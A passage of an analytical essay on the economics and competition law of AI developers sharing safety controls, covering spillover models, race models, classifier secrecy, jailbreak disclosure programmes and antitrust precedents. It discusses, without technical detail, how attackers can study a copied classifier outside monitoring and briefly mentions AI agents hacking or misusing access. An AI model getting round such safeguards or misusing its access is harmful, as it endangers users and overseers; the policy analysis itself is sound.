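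None of these arrangements produces as much research as society would want. At a spillover of one half, research of 2.61 per firm would maximise the combined gain of buyers and sellers, but either arrangement produces only 0.95. This calculation leaves out bystanders, who have the most to gain from safety research.

The 1988 model covers only two firms and research that cuts production costs, and the paper calls its analysis very partial. The firms in the model compete on quantity. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) found that the spillover at which cooperation increases research is higher when firms compete on price instead. AI developers compete on price, so their threshold may be above one half.

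### Which safety methods spill over

In an erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected a ranking, which strengthened the case for firms doing research separately. The original article ranked firms that collude on both research and sales closest to the socially best amount of research when spillovers are small. The corrected ranking puts firms that cooperate on neither closest. The erratum also lists three influences on the size of spillovers. Generic, early research leaks more than specific development work. A rival's findings are easier to apply to standardised products than to distinctive ones. Partners can also agree by contract to share everything.

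These influences lead to very different conclusions for different layers of a control. Linear probes and settings fit one firm's model and users, so the spillover is close to zero and it makes sense for the firm to develop them privately. The idea of using a probe does spread to other firms, through published papers and staff who change jobs.

Threat information, rules and test questions are generic. A rival that had Anthropic's list of nuclear risk indicators could use nearly all of it the same day. Text classifiers are only partly generic, because each adopter still has to tune them. A rival could get more than half the benefit of any of these, though a firm can reduce the actual spillover by keeping them secret. The joint-laboratory result suggests that such firms would do better to pool the work under an agreement on who pays.

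OpenAI and Anthropic introduced customer-held monitoring records about a month apart, which may be a sign of how quickly safety ideas spread. Either the idea passed from one firm to the other within weeks, or both firms heard the same complaint from the same kind of customer. In both cases, the feature seems unlikely to give either firm a lasting advantage.

### Free riding and other firms' accidents

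A company can stop rivals from copying a safety method by keeping it secret, but they still benefit when the method works, because an accident at one company can damage them all. Trout compares the danger to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, and lists the industry's shared reputation among the reasons AI developers will underinvest in safety. Other reasons include large upfront costs, spillovers and a race for market share.

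Suppose five developers could fund a research project that costs 10 and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If an accident at any of them would cost each developer 400 in lost business and new regulation, the project is worth 4 to each and 20 to all five. None will pay for it alone, although the total benefit is twice the cost. Blomquist and colleagues make the general point that companies pay the full cost of safety measures but cannot capture all of the benefit, so each has reason to wait for the others.

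One firm can solve the problem by funding the project alone if it has enough at stake. If the largest of the five would lose 1,200 in an accident, the project is worth 12 to that firm, so it will pay for the project and the other four will benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this possibility for powerful states, which may provide a public good out of self-interest. The same reasoning gives the biggest AI developers a selfish reason to fund shared safety work that smaller ones won't support.

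Defenders of private controls can answer that the firm at fault suffers most. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for instructions from a joint body. Zuckerberg's point about liability supports the same argument. But this incentive leads a firm to protect its own models and gives it no reason to produce knowledge that would prevent accidents elsewhere. The consequences also spread beyond OpenAI. Yildirim writes that Amodei called for a slowdown after a summer of hacking incidents involving AI agents, and the slowdown would apply to every developer, including those whose agents had hacked nobody.

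Competition can also make firms less careful than they would like to be. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, people played a race in which unsafe development was faster. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind, and their choices also depended on what the opponent had just done. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. The players were individuals in a simplified game, whereas companies have boards, lawyers and insurers to restrain them. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that each lab will take the time it needs, because a lab that is behind has the most reason to hurry.

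### Do shared safety gains make firms race faster?

One objection to sharing safety methods is that the benefit will not last, even if the arguments about spillovers are correct. If better methods make a powerful system less dangerous, developers may build or release more powerful systems sooner. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster with better brakes.

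*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how compensation can be strong enough to make safety research backfire. In its model, two states race to be the first to use a risky technology. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which rises by chance over time. In every period, a state can wait or deploy. Deploying the most powerful version it knows how to build makes it more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. A weaker version is safer but less likely to win. A state that reaches level 3 can win without any risk. Each side's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it wins, and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 called enmity.

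In one example, *e* is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster below about 17%, both states deploy it at once. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back. Above about 20%, both wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version, which carries a 5% risk.

Suppose that safety researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 15% and share the result with both sides. Working through the example shows that the chance of disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%, because two states that had been waiting now deploy. Even if the researchers cut the risk almost to 5%, the lowest the example allows, the race would still end in disaster about 5% of the time. With *e* at 0.6, the same cut from 25% to 15% lowers the overall risk from about 27% to 16%, because both states were already deploying their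 most powerful version. In this model, shared safety research increases the overall risk only when it leads states that had been holding back to deploy.

The model concerns rival states, whereas an AI company that loses a race loses money, not a war. This suggests low enmity, which makes backfiring more likely. Backfiring also requires companies to be holding something back, which they sometimes do, as when OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra. A misuse classifier exists largely to make releasing a dangerous model acceptable, so giving a rival a good biology classifier could lead it to release a model it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. That may be a good outcome if the classifier works, but sharing it has done harm if it only seems to work.

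The paper suggests that it may sometimes be better to share safety research only once it reduces the risk substantially, since small improvements are the most likely to backfire, but it does not conclude that researchers should keep safety work to themselves. Researchers could also concentrate on making less powerful systems safe, so that competitors choose those. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

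Gan's November 2026 paper models AI companies directly and finds a milder effect. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on research into more capable models. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 but does not guarantee a win. The main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the dangerous period at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

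A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers its cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up) by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the strength with which an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds, and *π* the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the threshold is about 8.3%. A rule that bound all three labs would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25%, since it would count the whole hazard and nobody would lose ground to a rival. Under such a rule the period would last 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

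Gan then makes safety research more productive at every lab, which is roughly what sharing the research would do. The labs respond by putting more computing power into capability research.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at the old pace | Research share after labs respond | Chance of catastrophe after labs respond | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
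| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

Faster racing cancels only a quarter to a third of the improvement. Gan's labs were already racing, unlike the two states that had been waiting, so they had less restraint for the improvement to undo.

The exact percentages deserve little trust, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The 75% is a judgement from a scenario. When Gan uses 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and fits *κ* to match that share. The model leaves out revenue from customers before the race ends, so it cannot test Zuckerberg's claim that buyers reward safer products.

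Gan's model can also test Zuckerberg's claim that each lab can slow down alone. If one lab slows to the pace that would suit all three, the other two cut their research share of computing power only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Zuckerberg also promises that Meta will spend a significant majority of its computing power on serving people, and urges others to do the same. In the model, a lab that halves its research share, from 50% to 25%, arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short because computing power keeps growing and the later stages of research run on more of it.

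Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. On that reasoning, a safety method that also reveals how to build better models would do less harm if every lab had it than if only a few did. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this because releases come late, firms keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what firms publish. A company that shared its methods while the others kept theirs private would give up its lead without slowing anybody.

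### What developers give away and what they keep

What developers do with their controls is better evidence of where the advantage lies than what their chief executives say. The main case is gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges whether content breaks a set of rules. OpenAI released its weights through ROOST in October 2025 under the Apache 2 licence, which lets anyone, including rivals, use and modify the model and which OpenAI cannot withdraw. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) describes the model as "one of the core components of OpenAI's safety stack" and the result of months of joint technical work.

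The adopter writes a policy, and the model applies it to the content and explains its reasoning. A dating app and a children's game can therefore use the same model with different definitions of harm. OpenAI gave away the software layer and left each adopter to supply the requirements, settings and most of the tests. The weights do not show which examples OpenAI trained the model on, or how the company combines the model's verdicts with other signals before acting against an account.

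A firm would be unlikely to give away a core safety component that it relied on to win customers. Releasing the model cost OpenAI little because it had already built the model for itself. OpenAI also benefits from the release because outside researchers can study the model and find faults in it, and ROOST launched a community of users alongside it. Most of the others who benefit run online platforms, and few of them compete with OpenAI to build advanced models.

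Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard fit the same pattern, since both are general text classifiers. Developers have been much slower to release controls that depend on one model's internals, such as probes, or on records of their own users. Anthropic has described its biology classifier and the reasoning behind its rules, but keeps the classifier itself private. Meta built Sentinel to watch Muse, and an overseer designed around what one agent may do would need rebuilding for another. In each case, firms keep the parts a rival could use least, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model favours working alone under those conditions.

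The companies calling for cooperation want to share benchmarks and give outside evaluators access, rather than share their controls. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up their joint standards body by early 2027. According to ETV Bharat, its main job would be to turn their public safety commitments into practical benchmarks. Anthropic has also promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, and OpenAI has said it will do the same. None of this obliges a firm to give a rival its classifiers or training methods. Meta also supports outside evaluators, so the public dispute is mostly about pace and who sets the benchmarks, and hardly at all about giving away the controls.

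Almost any developer could use another firm's threat information and test questions, and these reveal little about how the firm trains its models, so the economics favours sharing them. Yet developers mostly keep them private or exchange them in closed groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Commercial advantage is a poor explanation, because customers never see a threat list and would not choose a product for it. A more likely reason is that a published list of what a classifier looks for would also reach the people the classifier is meant to stop.

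## Does disclosing a control weaken it?

A firm that publishes what its misuse classifier blocks informs attackers as well as customers and regulators. The argument for secrecy is that attackers who know how a safeguard works have less left to find out. Park and Park (2026) point out in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* that secrecy also suits companies, because it shields their intellectual property and hides their mistakes. Most security researchers reject secrecy as a main line of defence, but they formed that view on ciphers and software, which differ from classifiers.

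### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy, and that an enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later stated the principle as "The enemy knows the system being used". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) quote both in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from the history of computer security.

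The principle works for ciphers because only the key has to be secret. The key is a string of digits that the correspondents share and can change. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer trying a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The designers can therefore publish everything else and let other experts search it for flaws. If an enemy gets a key, the correspondents choose a new one and keep the system.

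Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection because it gives the owner a false sense of security and tends to produce weaker systems over time. Publication does not guarantee scrutiny. OpenSSL's code was public, yet the Heartbleed flaw still reached servers around the world. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who holds that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

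### A classifier has no key

A learned classifier has no equivalent of a cipher's key. It sorts requests by what it learned from examples, and it gets some wrong. If it misses 5% of harmful requests, those get through even when the senders know nothing about it, whereas a stranger has practically no chance of breaking a good cipher. The classifier's secrets are also hard to keep, since users can see when the model declines a request. They are hard to replace too, because a firm whose classifier is stolen has to train and test a new one.

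Full disclosure weakens a classifier more than it weakens a cipher. Someone with an exact copy of the classifier can study it outside the firm's monitoring, so the firm can't promise that the safeguard will be as strong once its design is public. Kerckhoffs's principle still holds as a rule for planning. A firm should assume that attackers will learn the design, and should have identity checks, account monitoring and human reviewers that still work when they do.

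A control's settings, such as the score at which a classifier blocks a request, are the closest thing it has to a cryptographic key. A firm can change a cut-off much faster than it can retrain a classifier, and its rivals use different ones, so a leak at one firm does not expose the others. But useful cut-offs lie in a narrow range, because a very strict one blocks ordinary users. Hiding them adds a little protection but can't replace the other safeguards.

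### Who searches a hidden system

Secrecy also affects who looks for flaws. Park and Park model this as a game in which honest researchers and criminals each choose a system to examine. Researchers report the flaws they find, and criminals exploit them. The model assigns a cost to examining a closed system but none to examining an open one. Criminals usually gain more from finding a flaw, because they can sell it or use it for extortion, while researchers get some professional credit and perhaps a modest reward.

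Suppose ten researchers and ten criminals, all equally skilled, face one open and one closed system with one flaw each. Finding a flaw first is worth 10 to a researcher and 40 to a criminal, and examining the closed system costs 2. The only stable outcome puts all ten researchers and three criminals on the open system and seven criminals on the closed one, because anyone who switched would expect to earn less. Criminals then find the open system's flaw first 23% of the time (3/13) and the closed system's flaw every time. Raising the cost of examining the closed system reduces the number of searchers there, but those who remain are still criminals. Everyone leaves that system alone only when the cost exceeds 38.

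In the paper's fuller models, rewards vary from person to person, so some researchers examine closed systems too. Park and Park prove that, once enough people are searching, an honest researcher is still more likely to be first on any open system than on any closed one, and a criminal is less likely to be first.

In these models, "open" means easy to examine. Publishing a design makes a system easier to examine, and so does promising not to sue researchers. An AI developer could therefore get much of the benefit of openness by inviting outsiders to test its safeguards, even if it keeps its cut-offs private.

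The models do not cover what happens after someone finds a flaw. Park and Park assume that reported flaws get fixed, but note that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. If nobody fixes a reported flaw, it does not help much that an honest researcher found it first.

### What each layer gives away

Requirements are among the safest things to publish. In July 2026 Anthropic listed what Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow, in four groups ranging from prohibited uses, such as ransomware, to benign ones, such as debugging. The middle two groups cover "dual use" work, which both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic also said it had set a wider safety margin than for earlier models, so the classifiers block many low-risk requests, but it gave no cut-off. An attacker learns little from this, because anyone would expect a developer to block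 ransomware, while security firms can see whether the model will do their work and critics can dispute where the lines fall.

A test's method is safer to publish than its questions. *Fortress*, a safeguard test from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. It reports separate scores for risky answers and needless refusals. The scoring method is public, but only 500 of the more than 1,010 harmful requests are. Scale AI keeps a private set so that models can't score well by having seen the questions in training. This secrecy protects the test from developers as much as from attackers. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), an earlier edition of the 2026 research agenda, likewise recommends keeping evaluation materials secure so that developers cannot game them.

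Hiding the method as well is harder to defend. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish its framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports safety advocates' objection and adds that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. The column partly defends the decision because knowing what models can do in cyberattacks has strategic value, and it suggests there may not be much of a framework to hide yet. But the strategic value lies in the results and the test questions. The government could say who runs the tests and what result would delay a release without revealing either.

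Publishing evidence of a particular failure is dangerous until the failure is fixed. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, adds up four scores, one of which measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. On that measure, a public technique gets the maximum score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Software security handles the same problem with coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after allowing time for a repair.

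| Layer | Mostly safe to publish | Safer in confidence or kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Threat information | General kinds of misuse | Detailed indicators, active attackers |
| Requirements | What the control should block and allow | Examples that spell out a dangerous technique |
| Tests | Method, scoring, mix of requests | Questions about weapons, unused test items |
| Software | General text classifiers, evaluation frameworks | Classifiers and probes that guard one firm's live model |
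| Settings | That a safety margin exists | Cut-offs in use |
| Evidence | Catch rates, false alarms, time to repair | Individual failures until the firm repairs them |

The software row is the least certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released general classifiers, and each adopter adds its own rules and settings. A firm that used a public classifier unchanged as its only safeguard would be relying on attackers not to study it.

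### Sharing in confidence through the Frontier Model Forum

Some of what belongs in the right-hand column is still useful to other firms. Controls that firms build separately can share a weakness. If the first firm to find it tells the others, and all repair it at once, the repair is as fast as if they shared and jointly examined one control, and no firm has to hand over its software. In the earlier example, this would mean about 12 firm-months of exposure instead of 50.

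The Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel for this. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement covering three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that compromise a model's safety or security, including ways of bypassing its safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and may include details of who is responsible.
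- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

The Forum had already tried less formal methods. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people who misused its models, the Forum made sure researchers at the other firms heard about these publications.

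In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. A firm may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations. The exchange also has legal protections covering intellectual property and competition law.

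Outsiders can verify almost none of this. The Forum credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it doesn't name any of them or report how many items members shared or how quickly anyone acted on them. It is also describing the conduct of its own members. The May brief promised updates over the coming months, but in September the Forum's *Publications* page listed no later report on the exchange. An attacker would learn very little from counts and repair times, so the need for confidentiality doesn't explain why they are missing.

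The Forum does publish some of its shared work, including a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that is open for comment until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft closely resembles the one Anthropic proposed in July, though nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped write it. A common scale belongs to the requirements and tests layers, and every firm can use it without learning another firm's secrets.

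The Forum next wants to open the exchange to non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. Its February update described plans for a pilot, and in May it was still working on the expansion. Non-members such as SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, may share weaknesses with members and currently learn of them late or never. But each new participant adds to the risk of a leak. If each participant independently had a 2% chance per year of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 11% with six participants and 33% with twenty. The Forum could limit the damage by giving newcomers only the information they need to fix a weakness.

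The May brief warns that firms will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage, and it asks governments not to let participation trigger a duty to report incidents. These fears are a fair reason to keep individual disclosures out of regulators' files, but not annual totals.

### The older exchange for software flaws

Software security has a longer record of sharing dangerous information without giving any one company control over it. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has accepted reports of flaws, brought together the affected companies to repair them, and published an advisory once the repair is out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) present it as a model in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Unlike the Forum's exchange, the centre accepts reports from outsiders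 and eventually makes flaws public, so a company that does nothing must expect its customers to read about the flaw.

AI developers offer outsiders much less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a clear route for reporting jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both firms required researchers to sign agreements not to publish anything without permission, even after the flaw was fixed. It was unclear whether researchers could warn another developer whose model had the same weakness. Each firm also graded the reports itself, using criteria that researchers could not see. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google said such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a serious jailbreak in October 2025 and received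 only an automatic reply.

These complaints come from interested parties, since Barton-Cooper submits such reports and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. The unanswered email is a single anecdote. However, the companies wrote the confidentiality terms themselves, and Park and Park's reasoning suggests their effect. If, in the earlier example, signing away the right to publish lowers each researcher's payoff by 1, at least three of the ten stop looking. The share of open-system flaws that criminals find first then rises from 23% to at least 30%.

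Anthropic has shown that a developer can do without such terms. Its reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 is open to anyone. Researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities.

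The comparison with software has limits. A software maker can usually issue a patch, after which publication does little harm to users who install it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that an AI agent that misuses its access may leave "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He expects the most useful reports to concern near misses, which never make the news. In August 2026, a group of more than 120 organisations announced the draft SAFE initiative, which would collect incidents and near misses in confidence and turn them into reusable tests and detection rules. No single company would control its findings. A month earlier, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT centre, but it depends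 on developers choosing to respond.

### Topics that rivals can share at low risk

Some safety work reveals so little to a rival that sharing it requires no confidential channel. During the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and both countries gained from fewer accidents. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this case and judges four areas of AI safety work by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or let a rival do damage, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

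Verification mechanisms and protocols came out as the two safer areas. Verification mechanisms check claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and mostly confirm what a party has already said. Protocols, such as safety frameworks and common definitions of an incident, record what all parties already know. Rivals can agree on standards for protecting model weights while each keeps its own security measures secret.

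Bucknall and colleagues found shared infrastructure and evaluations more difficult, with large differences within each area. Shared computers could be used to train a dangerous model as well as to test a safe one, but evaluation frameworks such as Inspect probably expose nothing sensitive. Among evaluation methods, elicitation is the most sensitive, because a technique that brings out a model's full ability in a test can also make the model better in use. A precise test of a dangerous ability could also help someone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Tests of monitoring systems don't seem to carry the same risks, so tests of controls are easier to share than tests of what models can do.

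*The Singapore Consensus* lists similar "areas of mutual interest" and compares them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Its first example is the risk threshold, which belongs to the requirements layer. Publishing a risk threshold reveals nothing about the cut-off inside a classifier. The list also includes certain risk evaluations, about which Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious. The two positions are compatible if rivals share the evaluation methods but withhold the dangerous questions.

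Both documents rest on expert judgement, and neither measures how much harm sharing has done. Bucknall and colleagues also wrote about states rather than companies. Companies in the same country answer to the same courts, so sabotage is a smaller worry. But they compete for the same customers, which gives them more reason to guard elicitation techniques.

Firms can also check each other's models without exchanging tests. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), the two firms were negotiating a binding agreement in September 2026 to do this regularly, after a one-off exercise in 2025. Each would test the other's commercial models through ordinary paid access and keep none of the data. The tested firm would still receive every question, so the agreement would have to require it to delete the data too.

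## When competitors may lawfully cooperate on controls

The cross-testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating would be a contract between direct competitors. Such contracts get close scrutiny under competition law because rivals that agree to fix prices or hold back better products can harm customers as badly as a monopolist can. Rivals may still do research together, write standards and warn each other of dangers. Competition law mainly restricts agreements that take away a firm's freedom to offer something better, cheaper or sooner than the others.

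### American and European rules

In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal "per se", so the court doesn't ask whether the firms had good reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

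This kind of antitrust violation requires an agreement, so a developer that delays a model on its own judgement does not commit one, even if its rivals then decide to delay theirs. Firms that do agree can face legal action from the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who may collect three times their losses. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a federal decision not to sue does not bind the states.

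Two American laws give cooperation between competitors some protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and limit damages to actual losses. The act covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information, but excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. Felstead thinks some AI safety research might fit the 2015 act's wording, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly.

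In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

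EU Regulation 2023/1066 applies this exception automatically to joint research by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, provided they all get full access to the results. They lose the protection if they give up the right to do their own research in the field after the joint project ends. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers standards unlikely to harm competition if anyone may take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everybody can get access to the standard on fair terms.

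American guidelines had a similar safe zone until the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew them in December 2024. Under those guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members held no more than 20% of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The largest AI developers would probably exceed either limit if several of them worked together. Five small developers building a classifier would be much more likely to stay below it.

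### Two cases about cleaner cars

Carmakers have twice faced cartel charges over controls that protect the public. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing devices to reduce air pollution. The companies had run a joint research programme and licensed each other's patents on the devices without payment, much as advocates of shared safety work now recommend for AI. But the department also alleged that they had agreed to install new devices only on a common date, so that none would be first.

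In California, according to the government, the carmakers tried to put off exhaust controls until the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by independent manufacturers, and the carmakers then found they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models. They settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether their cooperation had caused the delay. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about those controls.

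The European Commission's decision of 8 July 2021 concerned Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by spraying in a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014 the companies held regular technical meetings, at which they agreed on tank sizes and the distances cars could travel between refills. They also assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

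The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before treated an agreement purely about technical development as a cartel.

The same companies had also standardised the neck of the AdBlue tank, discussed quality standards for the fluid and developed a software platform for dosing it. The Commission told them that this cooperation raised no competition concerns, but they could not lawfully agree on how well their cars would clean exhaust gases.

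Five AI developers could probably build and use a shared biology classifier lawfully. They would be in legal trouble if they also agreed that none would catch more than 95% of harmful requests, or that none would install an improvement before the others were ready. Agreeing that each would catch at least 95% would be safer, because any of them could still do better. Publishing that figure as a voluntary benchmark would be safer still.

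The California episode suggests keeping outsiders in the market as another safeguard. Regulators discovered what was possible because independent manufacturers had built their own devices. If every developer and every safety vendor joined one project, nobody outside it could show that the project was slow. A few independent teams are therefore useful even when they duplicate work.

The economics of research spending supports the same conclusion. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that share every result without agreeing on research budgets have less reason to invest. The alleged agreement on dates would have removed one of their remaining reasons, the chance to be first.

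### Ranking tests, tools, thresholds and pauses

No court has ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so the ranking below relies on cases from other industries and on lawyers' opinions.

| What competitors share | Legal risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Low | Exchanging release plans, or promising not to sell a model that scores badly |
| Tools | Low if open to all | Shutting out rivals, or promising not to build a better tool |
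| Thresholds | Moderate | Making them binding, or linking them to release dates |
| Pauses | High, unless a law requires them | Mutual commitments, monitoring and penalties |

Sharing threat information would rank below all four. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares threat indicators, model vulnerabilities and incident reports to the cyber threat information covered by a 2014 policy statement, in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange mostly fits that description, but sharing information about prices, customers, costs or strategic plans would not.

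Tests are nearly as safe legally as long as each firm decides for itself what to do with the results. But evaluating a rival's unreleased model can reveal its capabilities and release date, and Mondaq considers sharing either closer to the legal limit. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators. An outside tester that reported only safety findings to the other firm could reduce the risk of such disclosures.

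Competitors can lawfully develop a tool together as a form of joint research, as they did with the AdBlue software. An open-source tool such as Inspect raises few concerns because its use is voluntary and open to everyone. A members-only tool is riskier if outside rivals need it to compete. Sharing the cost does not create a legal problem by itself, but firms should avoid agreeing to pass that cost on to customers. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that an agreed minimum price for safer models could be illegal per se, even if the firms needed the money for safety research.

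The legal risk of a common threshold depends on what firms promise to do when a model reaches it. Developers could agree on who counts as a novice and which baseline year to use, and still make their own release decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and asks companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Holland & Knight describes one possible form, a checkpoint at which a model with a given capability must pass specified safety certifications before its developer continues. If competitors adopted such a checkpoint by contract, it would limit when each could sell its product.

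Pauses carry the most risk. Felstead's 2025 paper applies competition law to four designs by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a failed test for dangerous capabilities leads developers to stop work:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure alone. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause whenever any of them has a model that fails. A court could well call this an output restriction and condemn it per se.
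- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. This is easier to defend because the auditor is independent and the tests can be objective, but one firm's failure still stops another firm's work.
- A law requires the pause. Firms that obey it do not violate competition law.

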